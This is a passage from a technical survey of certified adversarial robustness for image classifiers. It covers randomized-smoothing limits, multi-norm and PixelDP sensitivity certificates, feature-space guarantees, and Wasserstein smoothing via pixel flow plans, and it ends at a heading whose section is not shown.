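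Real photographs are less redundant than enlarged ones, and how much extra noise they tolerate has to be measured. Yang and colleagues point out that the L1 radii with useful accuracy are of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas they would be seven times larger on ImageNet if its images were fully redundant. The comparison is rough because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes.

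Other impossibility results also depend on how much noise an image can tolerate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that smoothing can work for every base classifier only if the noise largely overlaps a copy of itself shifted by any permitted attack. An L∞ ball of radius ε has corners at Euclidean distance ε·√d from its center, and it reaches about that far in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The noise must overlap its shifted copy for shifts of this length in all of these directions, so its variance on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to d. The paper concludes that, as d grows, the noise will eventually obscure the image.

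However, their explicit bound is weak at realistic sizes. For an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a gap of 0.5 between pA and pB, it requires a typical noise of at least 0.087 per value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 2.6. The bound establishes how the noise must grow with d, but its constant still allows noise thirty times smaller than Gaussian smoothing needs. For independent noise, the tighter limit of Kumar and colleagues rules out most of that reduction.

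In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) describe a similar result by Hayes for a family of noises that includes Laplace and Gaussian, but they consider the bound loose because it relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A result by Wu and colleagues appears to extend the problem to L2. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), it shows that the L2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ·√d, so the limit is about 5σ and doesn't shrink as d grows. The limit shrinks only if the total length of the noise vector stays fixed while the image grows.

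### Ways round the limit

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the label probabilities under one noise distribution. Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits come from these certificates and not from smoothing itself. In one of their examples, the wrong label occupies a thin cone that starts at the image. Shifting the noise towards the cone barely changes the true label probabilities. But the certificate has to allow for the worst case, in which all the probability mass lost in the shift had the right label and all the mass gained has the wrong one. As d grows, the gap between the true probability of the right label after an attack and the certified one can approach 1.

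To see whether such gaps occur in practice, they took three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise and widened the noise slightly. If the winning class's probability rises when the noise widens, the standard certificate for that image cannot be the best possible. The probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so larger certificates exist for them, but the test does not measure how much larger.

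Yang and colleagues propose probing the base classifier with several noise distributions and certifying against only those classifiers that would produce the same results under all of them. The probing happens during certification, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true worst case, but the general proof requires a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. Prior knowledge about the decision boundary reduces that number. They also mention an earlier method, by Dvijotham and colleagues, that uses many statistics of the base classifier and takes about 100 times as long as one that uses only pA.

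More information helps only where the smoothed classifier is more robust than the certificate can prove. For the classifier that adds up all the values, an attack of order σ/√d changes the label, so further probing cannot certify a radius larger than that attack.

Yang and colleagues suggest a second way around their theorem, which is to exploit the presence of many classes, since the theorem covers only two. This does not improve current certificates, because they bound the top two labels separately and the theorem also applies to that calculation.

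Within these limits, certifying an L2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is hard to improve on for L∞, and Blum and colleagues call it almost optimal. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the expected largest entry of the noise with the minimum required of any noise under a related definition of robustness. The expected largest entry exceeds that minimum by a factor of order √(log d) for Gaussian noise and of order √d for the Exponential mechanism, a standard tool from differential privacy.

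Practice has followed the theory. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* tested several noise distributions with a different scale for each pixel and found Laplace best for L1 and Gaussian best for L∞. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) still credited Gaussian smoothing plus a norm inequality with the best certified L∞ robustness, but it cited 2020 work by Yang and colleagues for this and made no new comparison. Lin and colleagues also describe the L∞ radii of their faster method as inherently small.

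### Guarantees over several distances at once

An attacker may be free to choose between a few strong changes and many faint ones. If the same classifier has an L1 radius ε₁ and an L∞ radius ε∞ at an image, its label holds over both balls, and therefore over any L2 ball that fits inside their union. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, restate their earlier formula for the largest such ball, for the case where neither of the two balls contains the other:

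ε₂ = √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

A change outside both balls must have one value of at least ε∞ and a total of at least ε₁. The shortest such change puts exactly ε∞ on one value and spreads the rest evenly over the others, which gives the formula.

With the common CIFAR-10 limits ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the two certificates together give an L2 radius of 0.218. The L1 radius alone gives 12/√3,072 = 0.217, so the L∞ certificate adds less than one per cent. Both values are well below the L2 radius of 0.5 that most experiments use.

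For an affine classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, the two guarantees extend to the convex hull of the union of the two balls, because a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every line segment between them. The largest L2 ball inside the hull has radius 0.61, nearly three times as large. Croce and Hein conjecture that the extension holds approximately for neural networks, which are piecewise affine, and they base a training method on it. The hull can't serve as a certificate for a smoothed network, because the network's boundary may curve in between the two balls.

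Everything so far assumed that both radii belong to one classifier. Smoothing a network once with Gaussian noise for L2 and once with uniform noise for L1 produces two classifiers, so the better radius in each distance may not come from the same one. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) propose a hybrid of two such classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*. If both return the same label, the hybrid returns it with the larger of their two radii in each distance. If one abstains, the hybrid uses the other's label and radii. If they return different labels, the hybrid abstains.

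When both versions agree on the original image, the hybrid's label is guaranteed only within the smaller of their two radii, apart from abstentions caused by sampling. Suppose the Gaussian version has an L1 radius of 1.5 at some image, the uniform version has a radius of 0.8, and the attacker makes a change of size 1.2. The Gaussian version still favours the right label, but the uniform version may return a different one, and the hybrid then abstains. The hybrid can even return the wrong label if the change is near the edge of the Gaussian radius, because the Gaussian vote may be too close to decide. In that case the Gaussian version abstains and the hybrid follows the uniform version.

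On CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise to a Gaussian certificate with σ = 0.6 raised the average certified L1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783, with misclassified images counted as zero. The average certified L2 radius stayed at 0.742. The L1 increase comes from taking the larger radius or from images where one version abstained, and the stated radius doesn't guarantee that the hybrid keeps its label in either case.

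Pooling the votes would be sound. If half the noisy copies receive Gaussian noise and half receive uniform noise, and the prediction is the most frequent label overall, there is only one classifier to certify. Its prediction does not change as long as the average of the two lower bounds on that label's probability stays above one half.

Another option is to train a network for several distances from the start. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) does this without random noise. It uses interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values that each layer can output over all permitted inputs, so its certificates are proofs with no failure rate. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, a network trained for L∞ alone certified only 6.0% of images in L2, and one trained for L2 alone certified none in L∞. The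 norm inequalities are too weak to help here, since they convert an L2 radius of 0.5 to an L∞ radius of only 2.3/255, and the target is 8/255.

Their measure is union certified accuracy, the share of images certified against every listed threat at once. A network can have high accuracy on each threat separately and still score lower on this measure, because the images it certifies against one threat may not be the ones it certifies against another. Their methods therefore train on the sum of the L2 and L∞ losses, on the larger of the two, or on a random split of each batch. A further loss term aligns the network's output bounds under the two threats on images it already certifies.

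According to the abstract, this improves union robustness to 32.0% on MNIST handwritten digits, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet. The list of contributions describes these figures as improvements of "up to" those amounts, so it is unclear whether they are final accuracies or gains. If they are final accuracies, the network certifies only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images against both threats.

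## Adding the noise after a layer with bounded sensitivity

PixelDP, the defence of Lecuyer and colleagues, can add noise to the outputs of an early layer instead of adding it to the pixels and converting the radius afterwards. The layer is then the encoder and its outputs are the code, so the certified radius is the L1 radius for the outputs divided by the layer's K.

With Laplace noise, we must measure changes to the layer's outputs in L1, but we can measure the attacker's change to the input in any norm. The same noise can therefore certify robustness to L2 or L∞ attacks, with a different sensitivity bound K for each. Gaussian noise works the same way, except that we measure changes to the outputs in L2.

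### Computing K for a linear layer

The first layer of an image network usually multiplies the pixel values by a matrix W, which has a column for each input value and a row for each output. For L1 attacks and Laplace noise, K is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of W. Changing pixel j by t changes the outputs by t times column j, and the L1 size of that change is |t| times the column's sum of absolute values. Every other attack combines single-pixel changes, so by the triangle inequality it cannot change the outputs more per unit of L1 distance than changing the pixel with the largest column sum.

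K is just as quick to compute for Gaussian noise. Against L1 attacks, it is the largest Euclidean length of any column of W, and against L2 attacks, it is the largest singular value of W.

K is harder to compute when we use Laplace noise against L2 or L∞ attacks. The L1 size of an output change is the largest sum we can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each entry. So we combine the rows of W using every pattern of plus and minus signs, then measure each combined row by its Euclidean length for L2 attacks or by the sum of its absolute values for L∞ attacks. K is the largest of these measurements.

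For example, a layer that maps two pixels to their average and half their difference has a matrix W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The absolute values in each column sum to 1, so K is 1 for L1 attacks. Adding the rows gives (1, 0) and subtracting them gives (0, 1). Each result has Euclidean length 1 and absolute values that sum to 1, so K is also 1 for L2 and L∞ attacks. With b = 1, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 3.91 in all three distances.

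For a fair comparison, the noise on the pixels should be equally strong in both methods. The rest of the network can undo this layer, which turns the noise on the layer's outputs into noise on the pixels with √2 times the standard deviation. The table therefore compares this method with ordinary Laplace noise of that larger standard deviation, at the same pA.

| Attacker's distance | Radius, noise after the layer | Radius, noise on the pixels |
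|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.91 | 5.53 |
| L2 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| L∞ | 3.91 | 2.77 |

The layer increases the L∞ radius but reduces the L1 radius. A rotation can increase the L∞ radius by at most 41%, whatever the image size. This limit follows from Khintchine's inequality, which implies that no rotation of d pixel values can bring K for L∞ attacks below d/√2, compared with d when the noise is added to the pixels.

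K also depends on the signs in W. If the second output were also the average, the column sums would still be 1, but K would rise to 1.41 for L2 and 2 for L∞. Computing K exactly for a layer with m outputs means checking 2^(m−1) sign patterns, not counting those that differ only by flipping every sign. That is too many to check for a real network, so we need an upper bound instead.

For L∞ attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues use √n times the largest singular value or √m times the largest row sum, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of outputs. They offer these bounds for both Laplace and Gaussian noise, but the formulas limit only the L2 size of the output change, so they are valid only for Gaussian noise. For example, both formulas give 2 for a layer that copies four pixels unchanged, but raising every pixel by 1 changes the outputs by 4 in L1. Multiplying either bound by a further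 √m makes it valid for Laplace noise.

A convolution slides the same small filters across the image and multiplies each pixel value by each filter weight for its colour at most once. To bound K for L1 attacks and Laplace noise, we can therefore add up the absolute values of all the weights applied to each colour and take the largest of these sums.

Laplace noise is at a disadvantage to Gaussian noise when one pixel feeds many outputs. If a pixel feeds k outputs with equal weight, keeping K at 1 requires weights of 1/k under Laplace noise but only 1/√k under Gaussian noise. PixelDP's ImageNet model starts with 32 filters of 10 × 10 pixels, moved two pixels at a time, so a typical pixel value reaches 800 outputs. With equal weights, the pixel's signal would be about 28 times fainter under Laplace noise than under Gaussian noise.

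### PixelDP in practice

During training, a network can reduce the effect of the noise by enlarging the weights in front of it. The votes then look excellent, but the sensitivity K grows by the same factor. PixelDP prevents this by rescaling the columns of the weight matrix so that K stays at 1. For L2 attacks, it uses a projection step that pushes the singular values towards 1. Brau and colleagues point out that a few such steps only bring the matrix close to the required form, so a careful user would compute the largest singular value of the trained layer and use that as K.

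Lecuyer and colleagues also removed the step that standardises each image by its own statistics, because that step makes K depend on the image. They advise adding the noise early in the network, because multiplying many layers' constants gives a loose bound and because batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, do not fit the method well.

To avoid retraining the whole classifier for ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with noise after its first convolution. They placed it in front of the existing Inception-v3 classifier, then fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so K depends only on that first convolution.

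PixelDP gave the first certificates for a network of ImageNet size. With Gaussian noise, one model had 68.3% ordinary accuracy, down from 77.5% without the defence, and 59% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.09. A noisier model had 57.7% ordinary accuracy and 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2. L∞ results were much weaker. An earlier method had certified 91.6% of MNIST digits at an L∞ radius of 0.1. To match this through a norm inequality, PixelDP would have needed to certify the same percentage at an L2 radius of 2.8, but it reached 91.6% at a radius of 0.19.

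Another experiment on CIFAR-10 compared Laplace and Gaussian noise against L1 attacks, with each added after the first convolution. At low noise, Laplace certified 73% of images at radius 0.19 and Gaussian certified 65.4%. At higher noise, Gaussian was 1.5 percentage points ahead.

This comparison is a poor guide to which noise to use today. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) restate PixelDP's Gaussian formula in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* and call its bounds conservative. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, PixelDP's formula gives a radius of 0.55σ, while the later formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.33σ. The Laplace radii, however, may be too large. If the experiments used the printed formula that lacks the √2, correcting it lowers the largest Laplace radius from 0.22 to 0.16, below the Gaussian maximum of 0.19.

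The sensitivity method is still sound, and it works with the newer formulas if we divide their radii by K. Cullen and colleagues describe K as the sensitivity of the whole base model, but in PixelDP it is the sensitivity of only the part before the noise.

### Certificates in feature distance

Deeper layers respond more to what a picture shows than to its exact pixel values, which is a reason to certify robustness in terms of their outputs, called features. Adding Laplace noise to any encoder's features guarantees the same label for every image whose features lie within the certified L1 radius of the original's. The target distance is now the distance between features, so K is 1 by definition, even for an untrained encoder.

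However, the attacker changes pixels. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the transfer rule for encoders without noise and stress that we can't infer anything about pixel changes from the feature radius unless the encoder's K is bounded.

Attacks on perceptual metrics show how large the stretch can be. These metrics use learned features to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. The best known, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), adds up squared differences between the activations of a trained network. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) searched for pixel changes of at most 0.05 in L∞, nearly invisible to people, that moved the features as far as possible. Nearly all the attacked images in its ImageNet validation subset were more than 0.5 from the originals in LPIPS, a difference that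 earlier work treats as visible. Smaller changes of 8/255 lowered the metric's agreement with human judgements by up to 15 percentage points. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made the metric more robust to attacks but gave no certificate.

Features can also miss changes that people see. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs sends some changes to zero, even if it preserves length in all the remaining directions. A linear encoder from 3,072 CIFAR-10 values to 64 features ignores at least 3,008 independent directions of change. A certificate in feature distance covers these changes at any size, so the classifier must keep its old label even when they turn the picture into something else.

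*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses DreamSim, a newer metric that combines the features of three large vision networks, to illustrate both problems. It pairs an original image with an attacked copy that looks identical, and with a plainly different picture at the same DreamSim distance. A feature-distance ball around the original therefore includes either both the copy and the different picture or neither.

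A guarantee in LPIPS distance has the same limitation. Khan and colleagues cite a classifier by Voracek and Hein that compares images with stored examples. It certifies 40.5% of CIFAR-10 images in LPIPS distance and has 80.3% ordinary accuracy. The proof covers every image within the stated distance, but an almost invisible change can move an image beyond that distance.

### Encoders with a proved constant

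LipSim replaces DreamSim's encoder with one that provably never increases L2 distance, so K is 1. The encoder's layers rescale their weights by a formula that keeps K at or below 1, whatever values training gives the weights. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the encoder to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on human judgements about which of two images looks more like a reference image. The finished encoder scales each feature vector to length 1, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

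The certificate requires no noise. Let f be the feature vector of the reference, v that of the closer picture and u that of the other. The difference between the two distances is the margin f·(v − u). An attack of L2 size r on the reference moves f by at most r, so it reduces the margin by at most r·‖v − u‖₂. The choice therefore holds for

r < f·(v − u)/‖v − u‖₂.

This guarantee is measured in pixel L2 distance and applies to the choice between two fixed pictures. The table gives the percentage of cases in which LipSim agrees with the human choice, first on clean images and then with a certificate at each L2 radius. The training margin is how far apart fine-tuning tries to push the two distances.

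| Training margin | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

DreamSim agrees with people in 96.2% of cases, so provable robustness lowers agreement by more than ten points on a task where guessing gives 50%. Under attacks of L2 size 0.5, however, DreamSim fell to 46.3%, while LipSim still scored 82.9%. The certificates guarantee much less robustness than these attacks suggest. The version of LipSim with the same clean score has certificates for only 11.2% of cases, even at the smaller radius of 0.42. The true robustness lies somewhere between the certified and attacked scores.

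We could also add Laplace noise after an encoder of this kind. By the norm inequality for L2, K is at most √k for pixel L2 attacks on an encoder with k features. With 64 features, we would divide the L1 radius by 8, instead of the 55 needed when we add noise to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The smaller divisor helps only if the features remain distinguishable under the noise, since an encoder that never stretches distances may shrink them a great deal.

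Khan and colleagues tried to control K with a method that takes less computation. For each training image, they drew a random neighbour and penalised the encoder if it stretched the distance between the two by more than 0.032. The resulting networks resisted attacks better on MNIST. Under an L∞ attack of size 0.2, their accuracy was about 53%, while every unconstrained network fell to near zero. But 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit, so Khan and colleagues describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

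Random pairs would prove little even if none of them violated the limit. An encoder that responds to only one of 3,072 input directions stretches a typical random change by a factor of about K/55, but an attacker can choose that one direction. Lowering the limit does not automatically help, because it also shrinks the distances between classes that determine the feature radius.

### Smoothing in front of the encoder

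Many current vision encoders are transformers, and their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for images, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid the need for K by returning the noise to the pixels. They add Gaussian noise to the image, run the encoder many times and average the feature vectors, each scaled to length 1. Gaussian smoothing limits how fast the average of any score between 0 and 1 can fall, and a cosine similarity c becomes such a score when we write it as (1 + c)/2. Let S be the average of this score between the noisy features and the clean ones. After a pixel change of L2 size r, the cosine similarity between the averaged features and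 the original clean features is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

provided that r < σ·Φ⁻¹(S), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The attacker's limit is again in pixel L2, but what the guarantee protects is the similarity of the features, not a label.

Ordinary encoders do poorly because their features change too much under noise. At σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the similarity stays at or above 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP, a widely used image and text encoder, and 0.009 for EVA-CLIP, a related encoder. Adding a trained denoiser before each encoder and a small correction network after it, without changing the encoder itself, raised the average radius to 0.455 for CLIP and 0.363 for EVA-CLIP.

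Whether a similarity of 0.5 is enough depends on the task. Xia and colleagues derive the similarity needed to keep the same caption in first place when a system matches images to captions. If the best caption scores a and a rival scores a′, and the two captions have similarity ρ to each other, the image features must keep a similarity above

√(1 − (a − a′)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

Suppose the best caption leads a rival by 0.05 and ρ is 0.7. The required similarity is then 0.998, and even a radius of zero requires S to be about 0.999. An image with the average CLIP radius of 0.455 has an S of only about 0.94, so it would have no certificate against this rival.

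## Wasserstein distance: adding noise to the flow between pixels

A learned encoder helps with certification only if we can prove how much it can stretch distances. Levine and Feizi's Wasserstein smoothing avoids the need for this proof by using a decoder instead. Its codes list how much brightness moves between neighbouring pixels. The smallest L1 distance between the codes of any two images is exactly the Wasserstein distance W1 between the images, so the L1 certificate also holds for W1, with K = 1.

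### The Wasserstein threat model

Shifting a picture one pixel to the right barely alters its appearance, but it can change pixel values drastically at edges. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed measuring such changes by how far brightness must be moved. They divide each pixel value by the sum of all the values, so the image becomes a distribution with total mass 1. W1 is then the smallest possible sum of mass times distance moved when turning one image into the other.

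To write this as a formula, let Π(p, q) be the mass that goes from pixel p to pixel q and C(p, q) the distance between them. Then

W1(x, x′) = min Σ Π(p, q)·C(p, q),

where the minimum is over all tables Π of non-negative numbers that meet two constraints. The entries for mass leaving p, including any that stays there, must add up to x's value at p. The entries for mass arriving at q must add up to the value of x′ at q. The cost and the constraints are all linear in Π, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

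A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. The distance between pixels can be the grid distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical steps, or the Euclidean distance. Wong and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, but the flow method works most directly with the grid distance. W1 therefore means the grid version here unless stated otherwise.

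Many verifiers compute the range of values that each pixel, and then each neuron, can take. Wong and colleagues explain why this fails for Wasserstein attacks. A typical pixel value in a normalised CIFAR-10 image is about 0.0003, so an attacker with a radius of 0.1 can easily empty any such pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them. Each pixel's range is then as wide as possible, and the verifier must allow for every pixel taking an extreme value at once. An L1 certificate avoids this because it limits the total change rather than the change to each pixel.

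Normalisation also hides changes in overall brightness. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided every pixel value of the MNIST test images by 30. This left the normalised images unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance was zero, but a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Hu and colleagues therefore restricted the threat model to altered images with the same total brightness as the original and every pixel value between 0 and 1.

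A smoothed classifier that normalises every input gives a dimmed image the same votes as the original, apart from rounding, so its certificate covers dimming too. But if the system multiplies the noisy image by the input's original total, for example to return the values to the range the network expects, the certificate covers only changes that preserve the total.

The pixel range also matters when testing a certificate with attacks. The attack of Wong and colleagues brings the altered image inside the permitted Wasserstein ball, then clips its pixel values to between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues found that clipping can push the image back out of the ball. With their stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the permitted distance by 50% on average and in some cases by over 200%. An image that appears to break a certificate is a counterexample only if it is still within the certified radius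 after clipping.

### Flows along a row of three pixels

The method is easiest to follow on an image with a single row of pixels. Let δ₁ be the net mass that moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and δ₂ the net mass that moves from pixel 2 to pixel 3, with negative values for movement to the left. Any net mass that the first i pixels lose must cross the boundary after pixel i, so the flow δᵢ across that boundary is the sum of the first i pixel values in the original image minus the same sum in the altered image.

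Every transport plan must move at least this much mass across each boundary, and mass travels one pixel each time it crosses a boundary. So W1 is |δ₁| + |δ₂|, the L1 norm of the flows.

We fix a reference image and encode every other image as the flows that produce it from the reference. If the reference has all its mass on pixel 1, the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has the code (0.5, 0.2), because 0.5 of the mass has to move from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and 0.2 has to continue to pixel 3. The table shows the effect of an attacker moving 0.1 of the mass from pixel 1 to either pixel 2 or pixel 3.

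| Image | Code | W1 from the original | L1 from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the original | (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), moved to the next pixel | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), moved to the far pixel | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary L1 distance is the same for both changes because it doesn't depend on how far the mass travels. The L1 distance between codes equals W1, which is 0.1 for the short move and 0.2 for the long one.

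Adding noise z₁ and z₂ to the code moves random amounts of mass between neighbours. The base classifier receives

(0.5 − z₁, 0.3 + z₁ − z₂, 0.2 + z₂),

which still adds up to 1. With Laplace noise of scale b = 0.05 and a winning label that gets 99% of the votes, the L1 radius in code space is 0.196. This is also the W1 radius, so the certificate covers the short move but not the long one. If we added the same noise to the pixels and got the same votes, the ordinary L1 radius would be 0.196 and the certificate would cover neither change.

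### Flow plans in two dimensions

For an image with n rows and m columns, a flow plan has one number for each pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. There are n(m − 1) horizontal pairs and m(n − 1) vertical pairs, which makes 1,512 numbers for a 28 × 28 MNIST digit. To apply the plan, we add to each pixel the flow from the pixels above and to the left, then subtract the flow to the pixels below and to the right. No flow crosses the edge of the image.

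Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, write this step as R + Aδ, where R is the reference image, δ is the flow plan and A is a fixed matrix. Each column of A has one −1, for the pixel that loses mass, and one +1, for the neighbour that gains it. Each column therefore sums to zero, so no flow plan can change the total mass.

A flow plan can, however, take more mass from a pixel than the pixel has, which leaves a negative value. Wegel and colleagues note that a random flow plan for a 28 × 28 image has almost no chance of producing a valid image. The base classifier in Wasserstein smoothing therefore has to handle invalid images, and it can learn to do so by training on them. It may also clip the negative values to zero, since any processing is allowed after the noise is added.

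Unlike a row of pixels, a two-dimensional image can be produced by many different flow plans. Suppose the attacker moves a mass of 0.1 from the top-left pixel of a 2 × 2 image to the top-right one. The mass can go directly, which gives the plan an L1 norm of 0.1, or it can go down, across and up again, which gives a norm of 0.3. We can also split the mass between the two routes, or add a circular flow, which leaves the image unchanged because all its mass returns to where it started.

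Every 2 × 2 block of pixels allows such a circular flow, and larger loops are combinations of these small ones. A 28 × 28 image has 27 × 27 = 729 overlapping blocks, so we can vary 729 of the 1,512 numbers in its code independently without changing the image, as long as we adjust the other numbers to compensate. The L1 distance between two arbitrarily chosen codes is therefore a poor measure of the distance between their images. W1 is the smallest L1 distance between any code for one image and any code for the other.

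### Why the smallest flow plan has norm W1

This result comes from *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison*, in which Ling and Okada wanted to compute the Wasserstein distance faster. The original linear program for an image with N pixels has N² unknowns, one for each pair of pixels, or 614,656 for an MNIST digit. They proved that flows between neighbours are enough if we use the grid distance. Their program has two non-negative unknowns for each neighbouring pair, one for each direction, so at most 4N in total, or 3,024 for an MNIST digit. Levine and Feizi halve this number by recording only the net flow, with a sign for its direction.

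The proof has to show that neither quantity can be smaller than the other.

**The smallest flow plan has an L1 norm of at most W1.** An optimal transport plan between the two images has a total of W1, where sending mass m to a pixel k grid steps away contributes m·k. We can replace each such shipment with k shipments of mass m between neighbouring pixels, along any shortest path. Each contributes m, so the total is unchanged. Mass that stays where it is needs no flow. We then add up the movements between each pair of neighbours and let opposite movements cancel, which cannot increase the total. The result is a flow plan between the two images with an L1 norm of at most W1.

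**W1 is no more than the cost of any flow plan.** To show this, we convert the flow plan into a transport plan that costs no more. A transport plan records where mass starts and ends, but in a flow plan a pixel may pass on mass it has just received. Whenever a pixel both receives and sends mass, we pick one incoming and one outgoing flow and send the smaller of the two amounts directly from its source to its destination. By the triangle inequality, the direct route is no longer than the detour, so the cost does not rise. Each such step removes at least one flow into or out of the pixel. Once we have done this for every pixel, each one either only sends mass or only receives it, and the amount is the difference between its old and new values. The remaining mass stays in place at no cost, which completes the transport plan.

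Together, the two arguments show that the smallest L1 norm equals W1. They also show that a flow plan exists between any two normalised images, because a transport plan always exists. For example, each pixel can spread its mass over the whole image in proportion to the target's pixel values.

Anyone who implements this should check the direction of the flows. In Levine and Feizi's linear program, the mass leaving a pixel minus the mass arriving equals the pixel's new value minus its old one, which is the reverse of their own rule for applying a flow plan. The distance is still correct because W1 is symmetric, but the resulting flows would turn the altered image into the original.

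### Why an upper bound on W1 is not enough

The abstract of Levine and Feizi's published paper describes W1 as "upper-bounded by" the L1 distance in flow space. This is true for any pair of codes, but by itself it bounds the distance in the wrong direction for a certificate, because an image close to the original in W1 could still have only codes that are distant in L1.

For example, suppose each number in a code moved only half as much mass. The L1 distance between codes would then be at least twice W1, so it would still be an upper bound on W1. But every code for an altered image at W1 distance 0.3 would be at least 0.6 from the original code in L1 distance. An L1 radius of 0.5 in code space would not cover that image, so reporting 0.5 as a Wasserstein radius would be wrong.

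The argument that splits long shipments into single steps rules this out for the actual decoder, because it shows that every image at W1 distance ρ has a code at L1 distance ρ or less. That is enough to make the certificate valid. The argument that merges flows shows that no code of the altered image can be at an L1 distance smaller than the W1 distance, so an L1 radius of R in code space can't prove a Wasserstein radius larger than R.

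### From flow plans to a certificate

Applying one flow plan and then another has the same effect as applying their sum, because the decoder only adds and subtracts. If Δ(x, δ) is the image that results from applying the flow plan δ to x, then

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

Because of this additivity, a smoothed classifier can add noise in code space without computing a code. To smooth an image x, the system draws a random flow plan z, applies it to x and passes the result to the base classifier. If c is any code of x relative to a reference image u, so that x = Δ(u, c), then the noisy image is Δ(u, c + z), the same image the system would get by computing c, adding z and decoding the result. Every choice of c gives the same noisy image, so the 729 degrees of freedom in an MNIST code can be ignored.

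Levine and Feizi's theorem uses independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ on every flow. If

pA > e^(2√2·ρ/σ)·pB,

then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every normalised image within W1 distance ρ of x. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose any code c for the original image x.
2. Let x′ be an altered image with W1(x, x′) ≤ ρ. Some flow plan δ* turns x into x′ and has an L1 norm of exactly W1(x, x′). By additivity, c + δ* is a code for x′, and it lies within L1 distance ρ of c.
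3. Treat the decoder and the base classifier as a single classifier that takes codes as its input. By additivity again, the votes at x are the votes of this combined classifier under Laplace noise centred on c, and the votes at x′ are its votes under the same noise centred on c + δ*.
4. The L1 certificate for Laplace noise applies to any classifier, so the combined classifier has the same winning label at both codes. The smoothed classifier therefore has the same label at x and x′.

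The deployed system never computes c or δ*, which appear only in the proof. Wegel and colleagues prove the corresponding statement without noise. If a classifier of codes assigns the same label throughout an L1 ball around at least one code of an image, the original classifier assigns the same label throughout the Wasserstein ball of the same radius around the image. Their verifiers take a code as input, so their method has to compute one.

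The factor in the theorem is e^(2ε) from the robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, with ε = √2·ρ/σ. Written with the scale b = σ/√2, the condition is the familiar ρ < (b/2)·ln(pA/pB).

Levine and Feizi call σ only a "parameter" when they define the noise, but in their tables and their theorem for colour images they call it the standard deviation, which fits the formula. Many software libraries take the scale b instead. Passing σ to such a library makes the noise 41% wider than intended. The certificate remains valid, but its radius is 29% smaller than the wider noise would justify.

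### Euclidean distance and other costs

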